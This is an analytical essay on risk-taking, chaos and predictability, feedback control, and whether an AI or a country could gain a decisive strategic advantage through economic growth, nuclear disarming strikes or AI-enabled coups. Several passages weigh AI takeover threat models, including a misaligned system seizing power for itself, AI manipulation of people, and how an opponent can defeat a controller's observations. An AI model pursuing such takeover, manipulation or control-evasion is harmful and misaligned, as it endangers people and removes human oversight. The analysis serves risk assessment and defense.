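Samuelson had also argued that repeating a bad bet does not make it a good one. A colleague refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but would have accepted 100 of them. The chance of losing money over 100 tosses is less than one in 2,000, but *Risk and Uncertainty* points out that the largest possible loss rises to $10,000. If the colleague would refuse a single toss whatever had happened before, he would refuse the last of the 100. The 99th toss then becomes the last, and the same reasoning eventually rules out the whole series.

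Peters's alternative, ergodicity economics, does not use utility. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), a gamble is worth taking if it makes the player's wealth grow over time. The logarithm then comes from compounding instead of from the player's taste for risk. If gains and losses were fixed sums, the same approach would recommend maximizing expected value. Peters and Murray Gell-Mann argue in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that real wealth usually behaves more like the compounding case.

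This theory predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses compound. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) tested this in an experiment and found that participants did become more cautious, by close to the amount that would maximize the long-run growth of their wealth.

Expected-utility theorists reply that their theory never assumed ergodicity. It needs only the probabilities of the final outcomes, such as the full distribution after 100 tosses, and a person's preferences among those outcomes. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) interprets Peters as recommending that people maximize the growth rate of an investment. On that reading, his recommendation is the same as Kelly's and faces Samuelson's objection too. Peters is right that an average of 131 poorly describes what a player should expect. But a long-run growth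 rate cannot determine how much risk to take in a single round, so the expected-utility theorists have the better argument about one-time choices.

### The threshold for a one-time attempt

Let S be the value of success, Q the value of the status quo and F the value of failure, with S the highest and F the lowest. An attempt with probability p of success has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. This is greater than Q when

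p > (Q − F)/(S − F)

Suppose the company is worth $60 million now, and would be worth $100 million if the launch succeeded and $10 million if it failed. An owner who values every dollar equally should go ahead if the chance of success is above 50/90, or about 56%. With a 70% chance, the expected value is $73 million, so the owner should launch. If the true chance were 55%, the expected value would be only $59.5 million and the owner should not.

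S, Q and F can also be utilities. For a more cautious owner whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, the threshold is (ln 60 − ln 10)/(ln 100 − ln 10), or about 78%, so this owner should refuse the same launch. If failure left the company worth nothing, the utility of failure would be minus infinity, and success would have to be certain to justify launching, unless the status quo also carried a risk of ruin.

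### Waiting, retreating and splitting

Waiting can help if it brings information. Suppose 90% of products that would succeed pass a trial in one city, and so do 20% of those that would fail. A product that passes then has a 91% chance of success. One that fails the trial has only a 23% chance, so the owner should cancel it and keep the $60 million. The trial raises the expected value from $73 million to $82.2 million, before subtracting its cost.

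But a rival might launch first during the trial. If that left the company worth $60 million, a free trial would still be worthwhile unless the chance of being beaten was above 41%. If it left the company worth $30 million, the limit would be 18%.

A retreat raises the value of failure. If the company could recover enough to be worth $40 million after a failed launch, the first owner's threshold would fall from 56% to 33%. Preparing a retreat may also use up money that would have made success more likely. In this case it would be worth doing even if it reduced the chance of success from 70% to 60%, because the expected value would be $76 million. (Managers may also be able to correct course during the launch.)

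Splitting the launch into smaller ones reduces the risk without changing the expected value of $73 million. If the company makes ten regional launches, each with a tenth of the total at stake and an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of ending up below $60 million falls from 30% to 15%. The cautious owner, who would rather have a certain $51 million than the single launch, should go ahead with the ten regional ones.

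This works only if partial success is worth something. If all ten launches had to succeed for the company to gain anything, its chance of success would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

The launches also have to be independent. A hidden flaw in the product could make all ten fail together. In every row of the table, each launch has a 70% overall chance of success, but the share of the risk that comes from such a flaw varies. The last column gives the guaranteed company value that the cautious owner would consider equally good.

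| Chance of a flaw that ruins every launch | Correlation between any two launches | Chance that all ten fail | Equivalent certain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0006% | $71.7 million |
| 10% | 0.26 | 10% | $64.3 million |
| 20% | 0.58 | 20% | $57.1 million |
| 30% | 1 | 30% | $50.1 million |

With a 20% chance of a shared flaw, the cautious owner should keep the $60 million. If every failure comes from the flaw, ten launches are exactly as risky as one. More launches would not help, because the chance of total failure cannot fall below the chance of the flaw.

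Launching in one region first could reveal the flaw before the company risked the rest of its money. It would also alert rivals, whose response could become a new shared cause of failure for the other nine launches.

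## Chaos, feedback and the reach of a capable planner

The owner in the launch example had to accept a 70% chance of success. A more capable planner might foresee more of the problems and so raise that chance. Some writers on AI argue that unpredictability severely limits this kind of improvement, however intelligent the planner is. Their argument has four steps:

1. To achieve a goal in a complicated world, a planner has to predict the results of its actions.
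2. Much of the world is chaotic, so small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially.
3. No planner can measure the present state perfectly, and better measurement extends a forecast only slightly.
4. Beyond the point where forecasts fail, extra intelligence is therefore of little use.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a careful version of this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, and conclude that even this system could not be very good at some tasks. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, although in some systems the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

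### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 centimeters, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 centimeters wide. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, the ball hits the curved disk at a point where the surface direction differs by an angle of at least d/R. The reflection doubles this angle, so the error grows to at least (2L/R)d, or 5d, by the time the ball reaches the next disk.

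| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometers, about the width of an atom |
| 4 | 63 nanometers |
| 8 | 0.04 millimeters |
| 10 | 1 millimeter |
| 12 | 2.4 centimeters |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the ball might miss the next disk entirely. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for longer, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing it with better than atomic precision. This limit is too strict, because for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a meter per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow a position more than ten million times as precise. The extra precision would add only about ten bounces, though, and heat and tiny flaws in the disks would ruin the forecast much sooner.

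The same calculation works for any chaotic system. If each step multiplies an error by g, a starting error e grows to egⁿ after n steps. A forecast that can tolerate an error of E therefore lasts for

n = log(E/e) / log g

steps. Making the first measurement k times as precise adds log k / log g steps. In pinball, each millionfold gain in precision adds only 8.6 bounces, so exponentially more knowledge of the starting state buys only a linear gain in foresight.

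*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 at every step. A forecast with a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ lasts 49 steps, and one with an error a million times smaller lasts 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

This doesn't follow, because a small lead in foresight can decide a contest. The paper points out that a trader who can see five seconds further ahead than the others can dominate a market, and that a chess player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of games. It also reports that the chess program Stockfish was no more likely to find the best move when it examined about a billion positions instead of eight million. But the "best" moves came from a longer search by Stockfish, so the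 test could not reveal moves that Stockfish misjudges. AlphaZero, a neural network from DeepMind, won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its advantage came from judging positions better, which the test did not measure.

### Long-term goals

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a separate argument about goals that take years to achieve. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. They call writing a program or designing a bridge a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

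They argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals because sophisticated forecasts gradually lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb as the time horizon grows. An AI engineer might be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive might have little advantage over a human executive with AI engineers and advisers. This matters for whether an AI system could take control from humanity, because its opponents would be people with powerful AI tools.

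As evidence, Barak and Edelman use average scores from the Swedish army's cognitive test. In the table, zero is the average for all men tested.

| Occupation of Swedish men | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
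| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Economists | +1.0 |
| Medical doctors | +1.2 |

They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. The test could not have shown this, because its highest score is only two standard deviations above average. The averages do show that most leaders score well below that maximum. But among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence mattered less for decisions that involve more people.

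In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts gives another explanation for the Swedish data. If leaders also need charisma, and few people have both great charisma and great intelligence, leaders will have lower test scores than doctors even if intelligence is very useful for leading. AI Impacts also points out that it takes skill to find good rules of thumb for a chaotic system and to know when to use them. The benefit of each further gain in intelligence may shrink without reaching zero. AI Impacts therefore doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

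This criticism seems right. The data compare people whose abilities differ by a fraction of a standard deviation, so they can't show how well a system far outside the human range would plan. Barak and Edelman also expected training AI on distant rewards to be difficult, because the useful signal may weaken exponentially with the number of steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents on software tasks with many steps, although these tasks are still much shorter than a ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman's point about the opponents holds either way.

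### What the chaos argument leaves open

Critics reply that the four-step argument applies to people as well as to AI, so it would also show that people can't achieve difficult long-term goals. But people eradicated smallpox without being able to predict each outbreak. Health workers looked for new cases and vaccinated the people around them.

Nobody has shown that people have already discovered most of the world's useful regularities, as a defender of the argument might claim in order to conclude that a superintelligence would find little except chaos. Continuing scientific progress is evidence against that claim. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) argues that the existence of a limit does not mean that people are close to it. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were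 about events 100 days away. They tripled their range by reasoning better, without the exponentially better measurements that the pinball calculation would require. But the article also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, so some questions may be too hard for anyone to forecast.

Pinball players also deal with chaos by avoiding it. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and repeat. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it does not limit a player's score.

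The chaos argument does rule out some plans. AI Impacts mentions a story in which an AI system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a long chain of events that ends with the system building deadly factories. No planner could calculate such a chain in advance, because the result would depend on details too small to measure.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to manipulation. Networks of neurons can be chaotic, with errors growing substantially in less than a second, so even a near-perfect simulation of someone's brain might soon stop matching the person. This would make it hard to choose the perfect words by testing them on a simulation. But the chaos is much weaker evidence that people are hard to manipulate, since con artists succeed without a simulation, by watching how their victims react.

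### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, uses chess to make another reply. An observer can be confident that a much stronger player will beat a weaker one without being able to predict the moves. Anyone who could predict all of the stronger player's moves could play just as well. The exact final position is a microstate, and the projection reduces it to a win, a draw or a loss. The stronger player can win in many different ways, so an observer can predict the result without predicting the position.

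Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest human rating ever was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs are above 3600. With a gap of 718 points, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−718/400)) ≈ 0.98

per game, where a draw counts as half a win. This is a rough figure, because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

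The inference works for chess because both sides start with equal forces, nothing outside the board affects the game, and ratings summarize a long record of games under the same rules. It can fail when these conditions change. A program that starts with only a king cannot win, however well it plays. AI Impacts notes that almost everyone learns to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so greater intelligence gives no advantage against a competent opponent. It also doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random.

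Luck matters too, especially in a short contest. If the more skilled side has a 55% chance of winning each round, and the rounds are independent and equally important, it has an 82% chance of winning most of 100 rounds and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000. A small advantage can't accumulate this way if losing one round ends the contest.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that poker and war are very uncertain but that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. Yudkowsky is therefore right that unpredictable moves don't make the outcome unpredictable. But a new kind of contest has no ratings, so we can tell that the more skilled side has the advantage, but not how large the advantage is.

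### Correcting the ball at every bounce

A planner can also observe what happens and adjust. Suppose a device could see the pinball before every bounce and shift its path slightly. (Real machines have nothing like this among the disks, which is one reason players prefer to keep the ball near the flippers.)

The device needs little information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Forecasting 12 bounces from the start requires a measurement about 5¹², or 244 million, times finer than the final tolerance, which takes about 28 bits. Correcting the path at each bounce takes only slightly more than log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, each time. The total over 12 bounces is about the same, but it comes from 12 rough measurements instead of one very precise one. The device can also continue indefinitely at the same rate per bounce, whereas forecasting 1,000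 bounces from the start would require a precision of one part in 10⁶⁹⁹.

Suppose the device has to keep the ball in a lane 12 millimeters wide. A sensor divides the lane into equal slots and reports which slot the ball is in. The bounce then makes the range of possible positions five times as wide, and the device shifts the ball to center this range in the lane.

| Number of slots | Width of a slot | Range of positions after the bounce |
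|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 mm | 15 mm |
| 5 | 2.4 mm | 12 mm |
| 6 | 2 mm | 10 mm |

With four slots, the range no longer fits in the lane. With five it just fits, but even the slightest disturbances will add up until it doesn't fit. Six slots leave 2 millimeters to spare, so the device can tolerate disturbances of up to 1 millimeter in either direction.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. If each step multiplies a deviation by *a* and adds a random disturbance, the controller needs at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down, and that number is enough. For *a* = 5, this is six messages, or 2.58 bits per step. Earlier work showed that an average of about log₂ *a* bits is enough if message length can vary. Because disturbances can occasionally be very large, the controller must sometimes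 check whether the ball has left the lane and, if it has, search a wider and wider area until it finds the ball.

This is a case of the data-rate theorem. *On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) describes the theorem as setting the channel capacity, in bits per second, below which no controller can stabilize an unstable system. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains that when several deviations grow at once, the threshold depends only on the product of their growth factors. Deviations that shrink on their own do not raise it. If one deviation grows fivefold per step and another doubles, the controller needs more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per step.

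The theorem also limits intelligent controllers, since reasoning cannot replace the missing bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a related limit for any system. Each bit a controller learns by observation lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without observing. But a controller needs only a constant amount of information per step, while the precision needed for a single forecast grows exponentially with the forecast's length.

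### Controlling chaos in the laboratory

Around 1950 John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control unstable processes with small, well-placed pushes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in 1985, arguing that a small push would only turn one chaotic motion into another. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaotic motion with small pushes.

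Their method uses the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating motions, all unstable. The system occasionally passes close to each one but soon moves away. The controller chooses one of these motions, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small change to an adjustable setting at every step to keep the system there.

For a system with one variable x and one setting p, let δx be the distance from the target. The next distance is approximately Uδx + Vδp, where U and V measure how strongly the next value responds to x and to p. To make it zero, the controller changes the setting by

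δp = −(U/V) δx

The rule that replaces x with rx(1 − x) is chaotic when r is 3.9. The value 0.7436 repeats, but a deviation from it nearly doubles at each step. If x is 0.005 too high and r is unchanged, x will be 0.0096 too low after one step. The formula gives an increase in r of 0.05, about 1.3%, for that step. The next value is then only 0.0002 too low, and the following corrections can be much smaller.

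The first laboratory test came the same year and used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip that becomes stiffer or softer as a magnetic field changes. An oscillating field made the ribbon bend chaotically. By adjusting the field slightly, the experimenters held the ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle or every second cycle, and switched between the two at will. They had no equations for the ribbon and learned from measurements how it responded.

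*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists later successes with lasers, electrical circuits, heated fluids and chemical reactions, but notes that the method is often slow. This is partly because the controller has to wait for the system to approach the target. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported an experiment that shortened the wait. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so a few well-chosen ones can quickly steer it toward a desired state.

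Attempts to control living tissue with feedback have had mixed results. *Advances in Cardiac Pacing* reports that feedback from a pacing device stabilized an unstable pattern of electrical conduction in the heart in 52 of 54 attempts, in five patients. That pattern alternated from beat to beat and was not chaotic. *Noise-Limited Failure of OGY Chaos Control in Regulating Monosynaptic Reflex Variability* reports that an attempt to steady a reflex in the spinal cords of living cats failed because of noise.

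### What feedback requires, and how opponents can deny it

Unlike a ribbon, an opponent may try to escape control, starting by attacking the controller's observations. Feng, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2018), in *Data Rates for Stabilizing Control under Denial-of-Service Attacks*, studied an attacker who blocks some of a sensor's messages. The number of bits per message that guarantees stability rises in proportion to 1/(1 − s), where s reflects how often and for how long the attacker blocks the channel. The guarantee requires twice as many bits at s = 0.5 as at s = 0, and ten times as many at s = 0.9. It disappears as s approaches 1. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't forge messages or block the controller's commands. False readings could be worse than missing ones, because they could make the controller push in the wrong direction.

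Feedback must also be fast enough. If the pinball device reacts two bounces late, a disturbance of 1 millimeter will have grown to 25 millimeters. Speed can also make up for poor prediction. A robot at the University of Tokyo wins at rock-paper-scissors even against people who choose at random, because it watches the hand with a high-speed camera and responds within milliseconds. An opponent can remove this advantage by hiding a move until it is too late to respond, as in a surprise attack.

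The controller also needs enough force. In the 12-millimeter lane, the device must be able to shift the ball by up to 25 millimeters. Suppose that is its maximum and someone knocks the ball 7 millimeters off center. The next bounce would put the ball 35 millimeters off, and the device can reduce that only to 10. Even with full corrections, the ball is 25 millimeters off after the next bounce and 100 after the one following. An opponent that can push harder than the controller therefore doesn't need to outthink it. Lack of force also limits control of the weather, which AI Impacts says would require adjusting interventions every day.

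Finally, the planner has to survive its errors, because feedback corrects a deviation only after it has appeared. A pinball player who loses the last ball can't use what went wrong to save the game. If the first serious failure is final, the threshold for a one-time attempt applies, although the planner may still be able to correct smaller errors. Opponents can make early errors more damaging by responding to the first sign of a plan. For example, a thief might try a small transfer to learn how a bank's security works, but if the bank notices and freezes the account, the thief can't try again.

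## What a decisive strategic advantage would require predicting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a country, a company, a small group or an AI system.

Unpredictability protects people from such an actor only if its success depends on something unpredictable. If success depends on totals, such as economic output or the size of an army, the actor doesn't need to predict what each person will do, so their unpredictability doesn't protect anyone. Unpredictability may be an obstacle when success depends on a single event, such as whether one officer refuses an order or one secret leaks.

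Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Which quantity decides success?
2. Does that quantity self-average, or can one person or event change it?
3. How large is the actor's margin, compared with the likely error in its estimates?
4. Can the actor notice its errors and correct them in time?

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route relies on totals more than the other routes do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is about whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do mental and physical work.

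In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and steady growth at equal rates leaves their relative sizes unchanged. With AGI, a country could use its output to build more workers, who would then produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy grew. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output. By the time its output has doubled, its share is 67%. After a tenfold increase the share is 86%, and after a hundredfold increase it is 98%. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.)

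The leader needs more than half of world output at the start. Otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25%. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. Since eight times 25% would exceed 100%, the calculation here multiplies the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the US 73%. The US and its allies already produce more than half.

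Forethought's main doubt is that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries instead of making them, which raises their k in the equation. Output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), so the side with the larger kY₀ gets there first.

| Leader's starting share | How much higher the followers' k must be to cancel the lead |
|---|---|
| 51% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 133% |
| 90% | 800% |

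Fluctuations in individual output mostly average out in the total, because no single worker or firm produces much of it. But whether the leader can prevent copying depends on particular spies, leaks and sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, and American companies would compete to sell AI services there. Forethought concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

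In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replies that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems had replaced human researchers, since no person would know them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else, provided it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That is a big condition, because this route takes time and is hard to hide, so other countries could respond. Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention.

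Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. After nine months, the company would have $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but only $23 trillion if it doubled every two months. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but now considers fast enough growth more plausible. An error in the predicted growth rate applies to every factory, so it does not average out, and exponential growth magnifies it.

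### Military superiority

Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* why many people expect AGI to decide wars. A country with AGI could assign the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to weapons research and fly millions of drones without pilots. The number of weapons and the rate of production are aggregates, and under Lanchester's square law a large enough lead in them would outweigh most of what happens in individual fights.

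In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that the lead would be large enough. Weisiger argues that armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for example, depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

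Weisiger also expects opponents to find countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and netting against drones. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army's advantage would depend on how fast it could replace its AI-controlled weapons. This objection is strongest when the lead is small, since a country that had already outgrown its rivals could afford the replacements. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that do not, but expects a smaller advantage over an advanced army without AGI.

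Faster decisions would help an attacker correct its mistakes, but would also help the defender. *AI as Strategist* (2026) describes experiments that suggest AI agents would make dozens of strategic moves a day. Even models that identified the risk of escalation could spiral toward conflict, and people might be unable to intervene in time.

### Escaping nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons could protect a country far behind in both output and conventional forces, because its rivals have to consider its second strike, the retaliation it could still carry out after a nuclear attack. Goldstein and Salib discuss a claim by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent AI could find and disable an opponent's nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that earlier progress was slow enough for rivals to protect their forces, but that automated military research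 could put one country years, decades or even centuries ahead.

For this route, a very good average result may not be enough. Suppose a country has 300 weapons, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
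| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Individual failures average out over many weapons, so a planner could predict the share destroyed well. Whether any weapon survives is much harder to predict, because a single failure can decide it. The failures may also have a common cause. If there is a 5% chance that the defender has a group of weapons the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of destroying every weapon can't be above 95%, however accurate the attack is.

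In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that these uncertainties will probably preserve deterrence. One missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker can't rehearse the whole attack, and by the time it discovered a mistake, retaliation might already be under way. With only one attempt, it would need to be very confident of success. If failure would be 50 times as bad for the attacker as success would be good, it would need a 98% chance of success. Defenders can also respond with decoys and other simple measures that don't require technology as advanced as the attacker's.

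Experts disagree about how much an attacker would gain by destroying most of the weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90% would achieve little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. The US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The two groups use different projections of the same result. The academics distinguish only between unacceptable damage and none, while the government counts the cities lost. A planner who counts cities could rely more on averages.

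The argument for deterrence is weaker if AI advances faster than defenders can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that this could create dangerous periods in which a country's weapons are vulnerable. The US was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, though never good enough to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. A country might also be unable to detect a sudden improvement in its rival's analysis of existing intelligence.

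Even then, a leader would have to trust the analysis and order the attack. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that monopoly to take over the world. If deterrence holds, Goldstein and Salib expect the country ahead in AGI to win more proxy wars, but not to conquer nuclear-armed rivals.

### Seizing a state

A small group could instead take over a country that already had a powerful army and economy. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. Advanced AI could weaken that check if leaders replaced people with AI systems that obey only them, if developers gave AI systems secret loyalties, or if a few people kept the most powerful AI for themselves.

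The size of the group's forces matters less in a coup than in a war. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Whether a coup succeeds depends on how many people resist, and that number can depend on one person.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described riots with an example that also applies to resistance. Suppose 100 officers receive an illegal order. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other officer has, the third if two have, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. Now suppose the second officer waits for two refusals instead of one. Only the first officer refuses, although the officers' average willingness has barely changed. A planner could not predict the result from that average, even knowing it exactly.

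Replacing the officers with obedient AI systems would remove this uncertainty for whoever controlled the systems, but that person would have to trust them. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a leader who used AI to seize power could not easily use people to keep the AI under control, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

A group also needs better AI than its opponents. Forethought thinks a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a response to Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities, predicts that rival developers will catch up quickly. This would make a monopoly less likely but also let smaller groups cause serious disruption.

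Forethought suggests that taking over one country could lead to world domination if that country was far enough ahead in AI, but the new rulers would then face the obstacles on the other routes.

### When details stop mattering

Most of these routes depend on both totals and particular people or events. The larger the lead, the less the particulars matter. Suppose a side wins if it finishes ahead, and unforeseeable events change its lead by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The side wins 69% of the time if it starts 5 points ahead, 84% if it starts 10 points ahead, and 99.9% if it starts 30 points ahead.

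The bell curve is a poor model when one event can reverse the result, as a few surviving nuclear weapons might. Single events can also determine who gets the large lead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in which the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how. The armies and economies those men controlled were large totals, but who controlled them depended on details no forecaster could have known.

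The routes can also combine. Forethought's analysis of economic growth gives a coup as one reason a country might try to stop its technology from spreading. In that case, a few people's loyalty would determine whether the country tried to outgrow the world, and its success would then depend on total output.

Some writers doubt that even a very large lead would be decisive. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have little power to coerce it. The US was also far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Weisiger thinks that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would leave major obstacles to world domination, and that people might resist an AI-powered occupier more fiercely if they suspected its messages were propaganda.

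These examples are good evidence that output and weapons do not automatically bring political control, but weaker evidence about a country that no longer needed human soldiers or workers. The US left Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because the wars cost American lives and lost public support. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might not work against a ruler who could replace the people taking part. But replacing them would not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

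### What defenders can do

A defender can make itself unpredictable on purpose. Suppose it chooses one of 100 hiding places at random, and an attacker can strike 20 of them. The attacker has a 20% chance of success, however intelligent it is. This protection disappears if the attacker can see the choice before striking.

Experts disagree about whether AI will help more with hiding military forces or with finding them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI may improve deception and so preserve deterrence. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI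 in ways that exploit deception, which makes particulars harder to predict, and large numbers of weapons, which add to a force's total strength.

Defenders can also create many independent points of resistance. Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 99.4%. If 100 copies of one AI system replace the officials and all make the same choice, the chance falls to 5%. If the copies are instead split among systems from five suppliers, and each system has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance is 23%. In this example, using several suppliers would help, but would not fully replace the check that a large human staff provides. Forethought recommends using several suppliers for military AI, and also that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

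Goldstein and Salib warn that a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might let more people order a launch, or build a system that launches automatically. Either would make a successful disarming strike less likely but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Exaggerated beliefs about a decisive advantage can also be harmful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that US security would be endangered by an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces.

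Hiding and redundancy may keep a country from being conquered, but they can't stop its share of world output from shrinking if other economies grow faster.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Anyone planning to gain or prevent a decisive advantage needs to know how fast AI will improve. That rate is also an aggregate, since it depends on many researchers and large amounts of computing power. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most.

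| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, also well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
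| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
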